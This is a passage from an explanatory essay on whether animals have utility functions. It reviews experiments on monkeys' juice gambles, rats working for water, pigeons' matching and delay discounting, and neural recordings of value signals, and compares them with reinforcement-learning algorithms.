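The coin-tosser passes both of the weaker standards without preferring anything, and AG's averages are almost identical to the coin-tosser's. FL and NN switched to apple much more than a coin-tosser would, so they evidently responded to the prices. That response is better evidence of preferences than their passing the standards. Allen and colleagues also warn that this kind of experiment may have little power to detect violations, because the second budget line runs close to the combination the monkey usually bought from the first.

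The claim that a monkey "has a utility function" therefore means different things under different standards. Under the strictest one, an observer who knew the function could predict every choice, except where the monkey was indifferent. If only the monkey's average choices are consistent, the function predicts those averages but not individual choices. Allen and colleagues suggest that such an animal may prefer a certain mix of choices, for instance because it likes variety. An animal that meets only the random-utility standard has a collection of utility functions, each with a probability, rather than a single one.

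The choice of standard also affects comparisons with people. Experiments on people usually take one choice from each budget and apply the strictest standard, whereas experiments on animals have mostly used averages. If both groups passed, that would not show that monkeys are as consistent as people.

### Mixing juice rewards

Shopping experiments test only whether an animal ranks its options consistently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires continuity and independence, and researchers have tested both by having monkeys choose between gambles with juice rewards.

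In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021) trained four macaques for more than 10,000 trials each to read pictures of gambles. For two of them, the height of a bar on a screen showed an amount of juice and its width showed the probability of getting it. The monkeys chose by moving a joystick or touching the screen, and received the outcome of the gamble they chose.

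The researchers first checked transitivity with 141 sets of three amounts. In every set, a monkey that usually chose A over B and B over C also usually chose A over C. In 125 of the sets, the preference for A over C was at least as strong as either of the other two.

To test continuity, the experimenters offered monkeys a choice between a medium amount of juice and a gamble between a larger amount and a smaller one. When the larger amount was unlikely, the monkeys mostly took the medium amount. As its probability rose, they switched to the gamble, so at some probability in between they were indifferent. All four monkeys' choices satisfied continuity. A monkey that always chose the option with the largest possible amount, however unlikely, would have violated it.

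This was a mild test, however, because the worst outcome was little or no juice, which nobody would expect a monkey to treat as infinitely bad. The monkeys also occasionally refused to choose when both options were poor. Strictly speaking, these refusals violate completeness, but the researchers left those pairs out of later tests.

### A test of independence

In their 2022 experiments, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues tested independence in two ways. One was a common-ratio test, which multiplies every chance of a reward by the same fraction. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of 0.5 ml be 1 and the utility of 0.25 ml be u. If we cut the chances to a quarter, we might get these gambles:

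| Option | What the monkey gets | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 ml for certain | u |
| B | 0.5 ml with a 50% chance, otherwise nothing | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 ml with a 25% chance, otherwise nothing | 0.25u |
| D | 0.5 ml with a 12.5% chance, otherwise nothing | 0.125 |

The expected utilities of C and D are a quarter of those of A and B. So whatever u is, a monkey that prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

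Real monkeys don't choose the same option every time, and this complicates the test. A common way to model such variation is to make the probability of choosing one option depend on how much better it is:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−λd))

Here d is the difference in expected utility and λ (lambda) sets how reliably the monkey picks the better option. Suppose u = 0.6 and λ = 10. Option A is better than B by 0.1, so the monkey chooses A 73% of the time. Option C is better than D by only 0.025, so the monkey chooses C 56% of the time. A fall from 73% to 56% is therefore no evidence against expected utility, but a fall below 50% would be.

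The other test, which resembles Allais's choices, avoids this problem. Suppose the monkey first chooses between 0.25 ml for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of 0.5 ml, a 70% chance of 0.25 ml and a 10% chance of nothing. The experimenter then replaces a 70% chance of 0.25 ml with a 70% chance of nothing in both options, which leaves a 30% chance of 0.25 ml against a 20% chance of 0.5 ml. If u is the utility of 0.25 ml, on a scale where nothing has utility 0 and 0.5 ml has utility 1, the difference in expected utility is 0.3u − 0.2 in both cases. So the monkey should take the safer option equally often in both, and even a small systematic shift violates expected utility theory if the formula for the monkey's variability is right.

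Three macaques violated independence often, but mostly mildly. Each did 18 tests of each kind, with many repetitions. Their preferences reversed in only nine of the 108 tests, and eight of those reversals came from one monkey. But their choices shifted significantly towards one option in 50 tests (46%), including 22 of the 54 in which the difference in expected utility stays the same.

### Weighting the probabilities

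Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues found that they could explain the choices better by assuming that monkeys distort probabilities. In cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe people's choices, a chance p of one reward and otherwise nothing is worth w(p) × u, where w is a weighting function. They used this function:

w(p) = e^(−β(−ln p)^α)

The two parameters, α and β, set its shape. For Tigger, the best fit was α = 1.86 and β = 0.42, with a utility of about 0.50 for 0.25 ml. A 50% chance then gets a weight of 0.81, a 25% chance 0.46 and a 12.5% chance 0.19. In the common-ratio example, these numbers give the following values:

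| | Safer option | Riskier option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 | Riskier |
| C against D | 0.46 × 0.50 = 0.23 | 0.19 × 1 = 0.19 | Safer |

So the fitted model predicts a reversal that no value of u could produce. This reversal is the opposite of Allais's pattern, in which people prefer the safer option only when it is certain. All eight of Tigger's outright reversals were also the opposite of Allais's pattern.

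The researchers compared the models with the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better:

| | Expected amount of juice | Expected utility | Utility with weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigger | 204.4 | 149.5 | 140.5 |
| Ugo | 144.8 | 118.7 | 114.4 |
| Aragorn | 216.8 | 115.6 | 110.4 |

Most of the improvement came from assigning a utility to each amount of juice instead of assuming that the monkeys valued it strictly by volume. Weighting the probabilities improved the fit further, but by much less. On a separate set of gambles, weighting improved predictions for Tigger and Aragorn, but not significantly for Ugo. The researchers acknowledge that a different account of the monkeys' variability might explain the violations without weighting.

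Expected utility is therefore only a good approximation to how these monkeys chose. We can still assign each gamble a number so that the monkeys tend to prefer the gamble with the higher number. But the theorem also requires that number to equal the average utility of the gamble's outcomes, which it doesn't for these monkeys.

### How people compare

People also break independence, and so have rats in earlier experiments. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues compared their monkeys' choices with the results of 39 experiments on people. Because those experiments used different gambles, they used the monkeys' results to predict which way monkeys would have shifted on the human gambles. The predictions matched the direction of the human results in 82% of cases, while always guessing the most common direction would have been right in 67%. The monkeys had fewer outright reversals than people usually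 do, perhaps because they had seen such gambles tens of thousands of times.

Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, compared the two species more directly by giving similar gambles to the monkeys Tigger and Aragorn and to 126 people. The monkeys played for 0, 0.25 or 0.5 ml of water and the people for $0, $10 or $20. A model fitted to the people's choices predicted the monkeys' choices well, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.83. But a model fitted to the people's violations of independence did not predict the monkeys' violations (the correlation was 0.08). The people were also more risk-averse than the monkeys.

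The high correlations may show only that both species prefer gambles with a better chance of the big prize. The violations are more informative, but the results on them differ between the two comparisons. The comparison that used similar gambles for both species deserves more weight, but it doesn't isolate the effect of species, because the people made each choice once, for money, while the two monkeys made more than 42,000 choices in total, for water.

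### Rats that work for their water

In all of these experiments, the animal chose between two rewards, but an animal can also choose whether to work at all. In *Rational regulation of water-seeking effort in rodents*, Reinagel (2021) kept rats in cages where they had to earn all their water. A rat could start a trial whenever it liked. It watched moving dots on a screen, licked a sensor on the side they were moving towards, and got a drop of water if it chose correctly, which it did about three-quarters of the time. The drop size stayed the same for a week or two and then changed.

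Four rats had access to the task day and night, and all four did more trials per day when the drops were smaller. This looks like the opposite of Crespi's finding that rats ran more slowly after he cut their reward. But Reinagel's rats had no other source of water, so a rat that worked less whenever water was scarce could die of thirst. An animal whose rewards change every few minutes, by contrast, can rest and wait for better ones.

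The rats drank up to three times as much water when it took less work to get. If they had worked only until they had enough, they would have drunk the same amount whatever the size of the drops. *When is it Worth Working?*, an account of the experiment from the same laboratory, notes that economists often assume demand for necessities such as water won't depend much on price. But rats need only part of what they drink, and these rats gave up the rest when it took too much work.

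Reinagel describes this with a utility function for a day in which the rat does L trials and gets an average of w millilitres from each:

U = (α + 1) ln(wL + 1) − wL − βL

The first two terms give the utility of the water. This rises more and more slowly until the rat has drunk α millilitres, and then falls. The last term is the cost of the work, at β per trial. The rat should stop when one more trial would no longer increase U, which happens when it has drunk

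H = (αw − β)/(w + β)

If work costs nothing (β = 0), then H = α, and the rat drinks the same amount at every price. With α = 25 and β = 0.01, which Reinagel uses as an illustration, the best plan depends on the price:

| Average water per trial | Trials per day | Water per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 ml | 1,533 | 7.7 ml |
| 0.02 ml | 817 | 16.3 ml |
| 0.1 ml | 226 | 22.6 ml |

The rat with the smallest drops works nearly seven times as hard as the one with the largest but drinks a third as much. Reinagel adjusted α and β for each rat and got curves that followed the main features of the data.

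### What a good fit leaves open

Reinagel chose the equation to fit these observations and says the data do not test the theory. In a further comparison, four rats worked either around the clock or for two hours a day. For two of them, the utility model did much better than a model in which the rat aims for a fixed amount of water on each schedule. For the other two, the models did about equally well.

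The model's most distinctive prediction is still untested. With the illustrative numbers, rats should start doing fewer trials once the average reward falls below about 0.0024 ml, and should stop altogether below 0.0004 ml. A rat that aims for a fixed amount of water would keep working harder as the reward shrank. Reinagel did not use such small drops because the rats might not have got enough water.

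Even a perfect fit would not show that a rat calculates utilities. We can rewrite the stopping point as

(α + 1)/(H + 1) = 1 + β/w

The left side falls as the rat drinks, so we can think of it as thirst. The right side is a threshold, which is 1.1 when the average reward is 0.1 ml and 3 when it is 0.005 ml. A rat that stopped when its thirst fell to this threshold, which is higher for smaller drops, would do exactly as many trials as the equation predicts without calculating any utilities. *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice* makes a similar point about the shopping experiments, describing demand theory as more a definition of utility than a theory of psychology.

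The timing of the rats' work is consistent with them repeatedly deciding whether one more trial was worth it, rather than planning a total for the day. In two-hour sessions, the model implies that the benefit of one more trial falls by half within the first 22 to 39 trials, when a rat has drunk only about 0.9 ml. The two rats that Reinagel examined did slow down early, long before they had made up for 22 hours without water.

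Reinagel suggests that neurons in the subfornical organ, a brain region that senses dehydration, signal the value of that next trial. In thirsty mice, these neurons become less active within moments of the first drink, well before the water has reached the blood. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody recorded from the rats' neurons during the task. If it is right, salty water or oil should make a rat slow down about as quickly as water does at the start of a session, even though neither relieves its thirst. Water injected under the skin just before a session should also reduce the rat's work less than drinking the same amount would. The utility equation can't predict this difference, because it treats a millilitre of water the same however it enters the body.

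## How animals choose over time: matching and discounting

In the shopping and gambling experiments, the reward from an option did not depend on the animal's earlier choices, but in the wild it often does. A bird that keeps feeding at one bush strips it, while berries ripen on the others. The textbook reinforcement learning agent is meant to take such effects into account, because it maximises its discounted return over a whole sequence of choices, but pigeons and rats often seem to do something simpler.

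### The matching law

In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961), Herrnstein gave three hungry pigeons two keys to peck. Each key had a timer that made food available after an unpredictable wait. The next peck on that key collected the food, and pecks before then earned nothing. Psychologists call this a variable-interval schedule. The two keys together offered about 40 feedings an hour, and Herrnstein varied how many came from each.

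The pigeons divided their pecks between the keys in nearly the same proportions as the food. This result became known as the matching law:

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of feedings from each. A pigeon that gets 30 feedings from the left key and 10 from the right should make 75% of its pecks on the left. Herrnstein's pigeons never deviated from the law by more than about 8%.

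Herrnstein's pigeons matched only because no peck could earn food for 1.5 seconds after they switched keys. Before he introduced this delay, two pigeons that got about 66% of their food from one key made only 50% and 56% of their pecks on it. He thought that food sometimes arrived just after a switch and so reinforced switching. Such undermatching is the most common departure from the matching law, according to the textbook chapter *Choice*. The rats in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* also undermatched substantially.

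Matching is a good policy on the schedules Herrnstein used, so his result does not show that pigeons fail to maximise. *Choice* describes a simulation by Howard Rachlin and colleagues in which the left key offered food every 30 seconds on average and the right key every 120 seconds. A pigeon that pecked only the left key would get about 120 feedings an hour, but it would get the most food by making 80% of its pecks there, which is also the matching proportion. *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* adds that matching is the best policy only for an animal that chooses at random with fixed odds, and that repeating a suitable sequence of choices gets more reward.

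### When matching costs food

The two policies come apart if one key has a timer and the other pays for a certain proportion of pecks. Suppose a pigeon pecks once a second. Each peck on the ratio key has a 1 in 30 chance of earning food. The timer on the interval key has a 1 in 60 chance each second of making food available, which then waits for the pigeon. If the pigeon chooses between the keys at random, its income depends on how often it chooses the interval key:

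| Share of pecks on the interval key | Feedings per hour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 120 |
| 8% (the best share) | 161 |
| 49% (matching) | 120 |

A pigeon can collect most of the interval key's food by pecking that key occasionally. If the pigeon follows the matching law, it pecks the interval key so often that each peck there brings, on average, no more food than a peck on the ratio key. It then gets a quarter less food than it could have, and no more than it would get from the ratio key alone.

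Real animals do about as badly. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) reports that in half a dozen experiments of roughly this kind, rats and pigeons typically lost between a quarter and a third of the available rewards. The paper attributes these losses to melioration, in which an animal shifts towards whichever option currently yields more reward for the time spent on it. The animal stops shifting when both options yield rewards at the same rate, which is the matching point. A meliorating animal ignores how its present choices affect what the options will yield later.

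In *Choice*, Mazur describes his experiment with pigeons, in which a single timer assigned each feeding at random to a red or a green key and then stopped until the pigeon collected it. To keep the timer running, a pigeon had to switch often and peck both keys about equally. Mazur then replaced 90% of the red key's feedings with three seconds of darkness. Pecking both keys equally was still the best policy, because an uncollected period of darkness also stopped the timer. But the pigeons made 86% of their pecks on the green key and lost about 29% of their potential food. In other conditions they lost three-quarters of it or more.

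Vaughan tested melioration directly in 1981. Favouring the locally richer option increased pigeons' total food in one condition and reduced it in the other. The pigeons spent more time on that option in both conditions. In *Melioration revisited* (2018), Bland, Cowie and colleagues repeated the experiment, switching the conditions back and forth, and most of their pigeons followed the local rates each time.

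The evidence is mixed. In a 1983 experiment by Leonard Green and colleagues, pigeons' choices fell between the predictions of melioration and maximising, and *Choice* cites other experiments that favour maximising. *The active time model of concurrent choice* also points out that melioration theory does not specify the period over which an animal measures the local rate, so a modeller can pick one that fits the data.

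Melioration and maximising predict the same behaviour when an option's payoff does not depend on earlier choices. Herrnstein and colleagues argue that economists' successes with animals, including Kagel's shopping experiments, come mostly from such situations. An animal can therefore choose consistently in a shopping experiment and still fail to maximise its total reward when its earlier choices affect later payoffs.

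### Preferences that reverse with delay

Animals also value a reward less if they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. Reinforcement learning programs usually discount exponentially, so that a reward of size A after a delay D is worth V = Aγᴰ. Many psychologists instead use a hyperbola, where k sets how steeply the animal discounts:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Suppose an animal can have 2 units of food now or 4 units in four seconds, and an experimenter then adds ten seconds to both delays:

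| | 2 units | 4 units, four seconds later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic (k = 1), no added delay | 2 | 0.8 | Smaller |
| Hyperbolic (k = 1), 10 seconds added | 0.18 | 0.27 | Larger |
| Exponential (γ = 0.8), no added delay | 2 | 1.64 | Smaller |
| Exponential (γ = 0.8), 10 seconds added | 0.21 | 0.18 | Smaller |

If both rewards are discounted exponentially at the same rate, adding ten seconds to each delay multiplies both values by the same number, so the ranking cannot change. The four extra seconds matter much more under hyperbolic discounting when the alternative is immediate than when both rewards are far away. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* notes that an exponential formula can produce the reversal only if the two rewards have different discount rates.

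Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, offered six pigeons a choice between two seconds of access to food after a delay of D and four seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. When D was practically zero, every pigeon preferred the smaller reward. As D rose towards 12 seconds, all six switched to the larger one before D reached 8 seconds. A hyperbolic discount curve with k = 1 predicts a switch at 3 seconds. When D returned to zero, four pigeons went back to the smaller reward but the other two kept choosing the larger one, so the birds' choices depended on their histories as well as the delays.

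Rats also reverse their preferences. In *Preference reversals with food and water reinforcers in rats*, Green and Estle (2003) added up to 25 seconds to the delay before each reward. Every rat switched from the smaller reward to the larger, except for one rat when the reward was water.

These results are strong evidence against a single exponential rate, but weaker evidence for the exact hyperbola. In another experiment that *Choice* describes, pigeons nearly always took two seconds of grain after a two-second delay over six seconds of grain after a six-second delay. When the experimenters added 18 seconds to both delays, the pigeons chose the larger reward more than 80% of the time. If six seconds of grain is worth three times as much as two, the hyperbola predicts the first choice incorrectly, because it assigns the larger reward a higher value for any k. It can fit both choices if the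 larger reward is worth only twice as much. The exponential formula can't fit both choices whatever the rewards are worth, because the larger reward came four seconds after the smaller one in both conditions.

A utility function over amounts and delays can describe a pigeon that reverses in this way, but no single utility function over whole histories, which specify the clock time when food arrives, fits both choices. At noon, an animal with the hyperbolic values above prefers 4 units of food at 14 seconds after noon to 2 units at 10 seconds after. Ten seconds later, it prefers the 2 units, so its preference between the same two histories has changed.

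In the pigeon experiments, a bird's first peck was final and the researchers compared choices from different trials, so the results do not show a bird changing its mind like this. Experiments on people come closer to showing such a change. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes one in which people chose a healthy snack more often a week in advance than when they could have it immediately. It also cites several later studies that challenge the hyperbolic explanation of such reversals.

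### Could the animals still be maximising?

One defence is that delayed food may never arrive, for instance because a rival takes it. If an animal knows the rate at which food disappears, λ, the food survives for t seconds with probability e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting. An animal that does not know λ has to average over the possible rates. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) presents a 1998 result by Sozou for the case in which these rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k:

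∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This discount curve is a hyperbola, and it flattens because food that has survived for a while is probably in a safe place, where a few more seconds add little risk of losing it.

On this defence, the animal still has a utility function over whole histories, because it wants as much food as possible and is unsure of getting it. Such an animal would not change its mind either. If the food was still there after ten seconds, the animal would conclude that the risk was probably low. With k = 1, it would then value 4 units in four seconds at 4 × 11/15 = 2.9, so it would still prefer them to 2 units at once.

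However, it is hard to believe that Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons discounted delayed food because they expected to lose it. If four seconds of food was worth twice as much as two, a pigeon that took the smaller reward must have expected to lose the larger one at least half the time during a four-second wait. But the food always came, in 320 sessions over 11 months, so the pigeons would need an inherited expectation of danger that experience barely changed.

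Another defence comes from optimal foraging theory, which *Research on self-control* (Logue, 1988) lists among the main approaches to such choices. A wild animal that takes a quick meal can start looking for the next one sooner. Suppose it needs one second to find each new choice. Taking 2 units immediately gives it 2 units per second, and waiting four seconds for 4 units gives it 4/5 = 0.8. With ten seconds added to both delays, the rates are 2/11 = 0.18 and 4/15 = 0.27. These numbers are the same as the hyperbola's, so an animal that reverses its preference may be maximising its food per second.

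But Ainslie and Herrnstein started a new trial every 60 seconds whatever the pigeon chose, so the larger reward always gave twice as much feeding time per hour. The pigeons must have been following a rule that works where quick meals save time. The defence therefore supports attributing a utility function over histories to an animal living where quick meals do save time, but in the laboratory it only describes the pigeon's rule.

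Even that rule does not fit every result. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, birds learned about their options in separate contexts. When two options had the same delay, 70% of the time the birds chose the one that had ranked higher in its own context, whereas an animal that compared only rates would have been indifferent.

A more general defence is that laboratory tasks are artificial and animals cannot know how they work. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, tested this with people, using a game in which the first of two options always has the better chance of an immediate reward. But the more often a player has chosen it in the last ten turns, the lower the chance of reward from either option, so the player should almost always choose the second. Most people failed to find this strategy. Sims and colleagues then gave each person's experience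 to a statistical model with no built-in bias towards immediate reward, and the model could also conclude that the first option was better in the long run.

If that is why animals meliorate, they may want the largest total but have false beliefs about how to get it, like the person who turns down a banana because they think it is made of wax. They could then still have a utility function over whole histories. Ignorance doesn't seem to fully explain melioration in people, though, because it was only partly reduced when Herrnstein and colleagues told some participants how to maximise. Ignorance also poorly explains the delay experiments, where each peck led to one reward and the pigeons had months to learn what each key did.

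### Learning algorithms that match

Machine learners can end up matching as well. The simulated dog had a single weight, θ, which set its probability p of sitting. If sitting earns an average reward of R₁ and standing earns R₂, the policy-gradient rule changes θ by this much on average:

αp(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

If the dog keeps doing both actions, θ settles only when they earn the same average reward (R₁ = R₂), which is the matching law in another form. The rule treats R₁ and R₂ as fixed, even if they depend on how often the dog has been sitting.

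Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, prove this more generally. Any learner that tries to maximise its average reward, but ignores how its past choices affect what the options pay, will match once its behaviour settles. They illustrate it with a game in which the chance of a reward depends on the current choice and the previous one:

| Previous choice | Chance of reward for choosing 1 | Chance of reward for choosing 2 |
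|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

A learner that matches chooses option 1 three-quarters of the time and earns 0.25 per turn. It would earn 0.4 by always choosing option 2, 0.45 by randomly choosing option 1 a quarter of the time, and 0.6 by alternating. In simulations, an actor–critic program and a simpler policy-learning program both ended up matching. Q-learning, which estimates a value for each option and favours the higher one, did not match. When set to favour the higher value most strongly, it ended up always choosing option 2, which still earns less than alternating.

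The loss from matching is often smaller than in this game. *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008) found that matching earns about as much as the best policy in many practical situations.

An engineer can also move a learner away from matching by lengthening its memory. In *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum*, Seung (2004) analyses policy-gradient rules that credit each reward to recent choices as well as the current one. If the rule credits only the current choice, the learner matches, and it approaches maximising as its memory gets longer. But a long memory makes learning noisier, because each reward also strengthens choices that had nothing to do with it. A short memory can therefore be better when payoffs keep changing. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* (2019) argues that primates depart from matching because they learn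 on both fast and slow timescales, which helps in a changing environment.

Programs can reverse their preferences over time too. Suppose an engineer trains two value functions, with discount factors of γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 per second, and has the agent choose by their average. The agent values 4 units of reward in four seconds at 1.4, so it takes 2 units now instead. If both rewards are delayed by another ten seconds, the larger is worth 0.46 and the smaller 0.35, so it chooses the larger. Masset and colleagues found that mice have dopamine neurons with many different discount factors, so a brain that averaged their signals could reverse its preferences in the same way.

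Matching need not be permanent, either. Sakai and Fukai show that the same learning rule can reach the highest possible reward if the learner's input includes everything about its past that affects the payoffs. In their game, the learner needs only its previous choice as input. A pigeon that matches may therefore have a learning rule that can maximise reward, but no record of its recent pecks for the rule to use.

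## Whether the brain computes a single value

Choices alone can't show whether an animal has a utility function in the computed sense, since Reinagel's rats could have matched the utility equation just by stopping at a certain level of thirst. Many neuroscientists think monkeys' brains compute values for every kind of good on a single scale and choose by comparing them. Others think brains mostly choose without such a scale.

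### Neurons that follow the value of juice

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The monkeys chose between two juices by looking towards one of them, and the experimenters varied the amounts. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three kinds of neuron that this experiment found. Suppose a monkey likes one drop of grape juice as much as two drops of apple, so that we can measure every value in drops of apple:

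| Offer | Juice the monkey chooses | Value of the apple offer | Value of the chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 1 apple | Grape | 1 | 2 |
| 1 grape or 3 apple | Apple | 3 | 3 |
| 2 grape or 3 apple | Grape | 3 | 4 |

"Taste" neurons signalled which juice the monkey chose, as in the second column. "Offer value" neurons followed the value of one particular juice, as in the third column, and "chosen value" neurons followed the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, as in the last column. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, a later analysis of such experiments, examined 1,378 responses from two monkeys and found that these three variables still explained the responses best.

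Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found evidence that the neurons were responding to value rather than to sweetness or volume. If grape is worth twice as much as apple, a chosen value neuron's response should change twice as much with each extra drop of grape as with each extra drop of apple, and three times as much in a session where grape is worth three times as much. Across sessions, the ratio between the neurons' responses to the two juices was correlated with the ratio between the juices' values. McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014), in a *Correction* to a paper that had proposed the rival explanation, acknowledge this correlation as the most powerful argument against it.

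The scale also seems to cover very different goods. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe an experiment in which male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters. The activity of orbitofrontal neurons varied with the values these trades implied.

However, the same firing rate can stand for different values on different days, because the neurons adjust to the range of offers. Suppose a session offers up to 2 drops of grape (worth 4) and up to 10 drops of apple (worth 10). If the neurons for each juice adjust fully, the grape neurons fire at half their maximum for 1 drop (worth 2), and the apple neurons fire at half theirs for 5 drops (worth 5). For the animal to choose well, the cells that receive these signals would have to give the grape neurons about 0.4 times as much weight as the apple neurons. So the firing rates are not on a common scale until something else in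 the brain converts them.

### Trading one juice for another

*Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2019) tested whether single neurons combine the parts of an offer in the way the animal's choices imply. Each offer was a bundle of two juices. One monkey, for example, was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice alone and 0.3 ml each of blackcurrant and grape. Bundles that a monkey likes equally form an indifference curve on a graph of one juice against the other. A neuron that signals value should respond equally to every bundle on a curve, and its response should change steadily from one curve to the next.

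The researchers recorded 694 neurons in two monkeys. When the monkeys chose between two bundles, 391 neurons responded to the task and 152 of these (39%) passed the test, including some that fired less as value rose. Another 57 neurons responded to differences between bundles that the monkeys liked equally, so they didn't follow the monkeys' preferences. Many others followed the amount of only one juice, but their combined activity matched the indifference curves fairly well.

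To pass the test, a neuron's responses had to show no statistically significant difference along a curve, which is weaker than showing that the responses were equal. But the same test detected differences between curves, and when the researchers combined the responses of many neurons, a computer program still couldn't distinguish bundles on the same curve.

### Dopamine and the curve of a utility function

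Indifference curves show only the order of an animal's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function also has a definite shape. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz looked for that shape in the responses of dopamine neurons in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014).

They first measured the utility of juice from two monkeys' choices, setting u(0.1 ml) = 0 and u(1.2 ml) = 1. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml, so u(0.76 ml) = 0.5. They then used an even chance of 0.1 or 0.76 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.25, and so on. The resulting curves were steepest in the middle and predicted what the monkeys would accept in place of 12 other gambles.

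The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without having to choose. In each of three gambles, the better outcome was 0.15 ml more than the average. If dopamine signalled prediction errors in millilitres, these outcomes should all have produced the same response. If it signalled them in utility, the response should have depended on the slope of the curve, or marginal utility:

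U(x + 0.15) − U(x) ≈ 0.15 × U′(x)

| Gamble | Slope of the utility curve | Dopamine response to the better outcome (effect size) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The dopamine neurons' responses followed the slope of the utility curve. In another 37 neurons, responses to different amounts of unexpected juice also closely followed the curve. For outcomes worse than the average, the responses of the neurons as a group were not significantly related to utility, perhaps because dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that their rate can't fall much further.

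Distorted probabilities could have changed the shape of the curve, although Stauffer and colleagues argue that they could not have, because every gamble used to draw it was 50–50. One of the monkeys in the independence experiments seemed to treat a 50% chance as if it were 81%. If a monkey did that here, 0.76 ml would have a utility of 0.81 instead of 0.5, and the curve would bend differently. The close match with the responses to unexpected juice, which involved no choice between gambles, makes a large error less likely.

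This is good evidence that monkeys learn from a dopamine signal measured in something like units of utility. As Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show where those units come from. It also does not show that the monkeys chose by comparing utilities.

### Choosing without a value

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that brains may be able to calculate values but doubt that they usually do. They use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale shared by all goods. They point out that someone choosing a flat can compare rents, then sizes, without working out a total for each flat.

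Such a process can still produce signals that look like values. When honeybees need a new home, scouts visit possible sites, which differ in about 20 ways that matter. Each scout typically checks only three or four of these, and does so poorly, then signals its impression to the others. Scouts from different sites compete for supporters until one site wins. A scientist who recorded the signals would find them correlated with the quality of the sites, although no bee had worked out any site's overall value.

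Neurons that identify the options could also be mistaken for value neurons. If the strength of a neuron's responses to three juices is unrelated to their value, the responses can fall in six equally likely orders. Two of these run from worst juice to best or from best to worst, so a third of such neurons would seem to follow value. This is a serious problem for experiments with few options, but much less of one for Pastor-Bernier and colleagues, who tested each neuron with 15 bundles on average.

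Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn a policy directly. In an actor–critic program, the policy needs to learn only which action to prefer. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the policy may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The program chooses perfectly, but those weights don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the last two are equally good.

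They also cite an experiment in which people learned to choose between two options that sometimes brought rewards, and between two others that sometimes brought punishments. When the experimenters later mixed the pairs, people tended to choose the less punishing option over the less rewarding one, even though it was the worse option. This makes sense if people had learned which option to prefer in each pair but not what either was worth.

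People who compute values relative to a baseline would also make this mistake. Suppose the rewarding options are worth 0.75 and 0.25 on average, and the punishing ones −0.25 and −0.75. If people measure each option from its pair's average, the less rewarding option scores −0.25 and the less punishing one +0.25, so they would prefer the less punishing option even though it is worth less. The experiment counts against a single scale for all situations, but not against computing values at all.

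*An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* (Sennesh and Ramstead, 2025) makes a different criticism, that research on reinforcement learning in the brain tends to treat mathematical "reward" as proportional to the juice an animal gets. No animal simply tries to drink as much juice as possible. This is a fair objection to experiments that measure value by volume, but Stauffer and colleagues measured the relation between volume and utility and found that it was curved.

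Sennesh and Ramstead's own proposal starts with simpler animals. Some sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans* respond to relative changes in the concentration of an attractive substance, so a rise from 10 to 11 has the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110. A worm can find food by continuing forward while the signal is positive and turning when it isn't, without computing how good one place is compared with another.

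### Telling value from attention and movement

An animal may attend more to a better offer, prepare to move towards it and then choose it, so each of these could explain a neuron that seems to follow value. An experimenter can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| What the firing may signal | What should change it | What should leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| An offer's value | The animal drinks its fill of that juice | The offers swap sides |
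| A planned movement | The offers swap sides | The preferred offer gets better but stays where it is |
| Attention | The animal attends to the other offer | The offer gets better but attention stays the same |
| The choice itself | The animal picks the other offer | The offer gets better but the choice stays the same |
| The juice's identity | A different juice replaces it | The animal comes to like the juice less |

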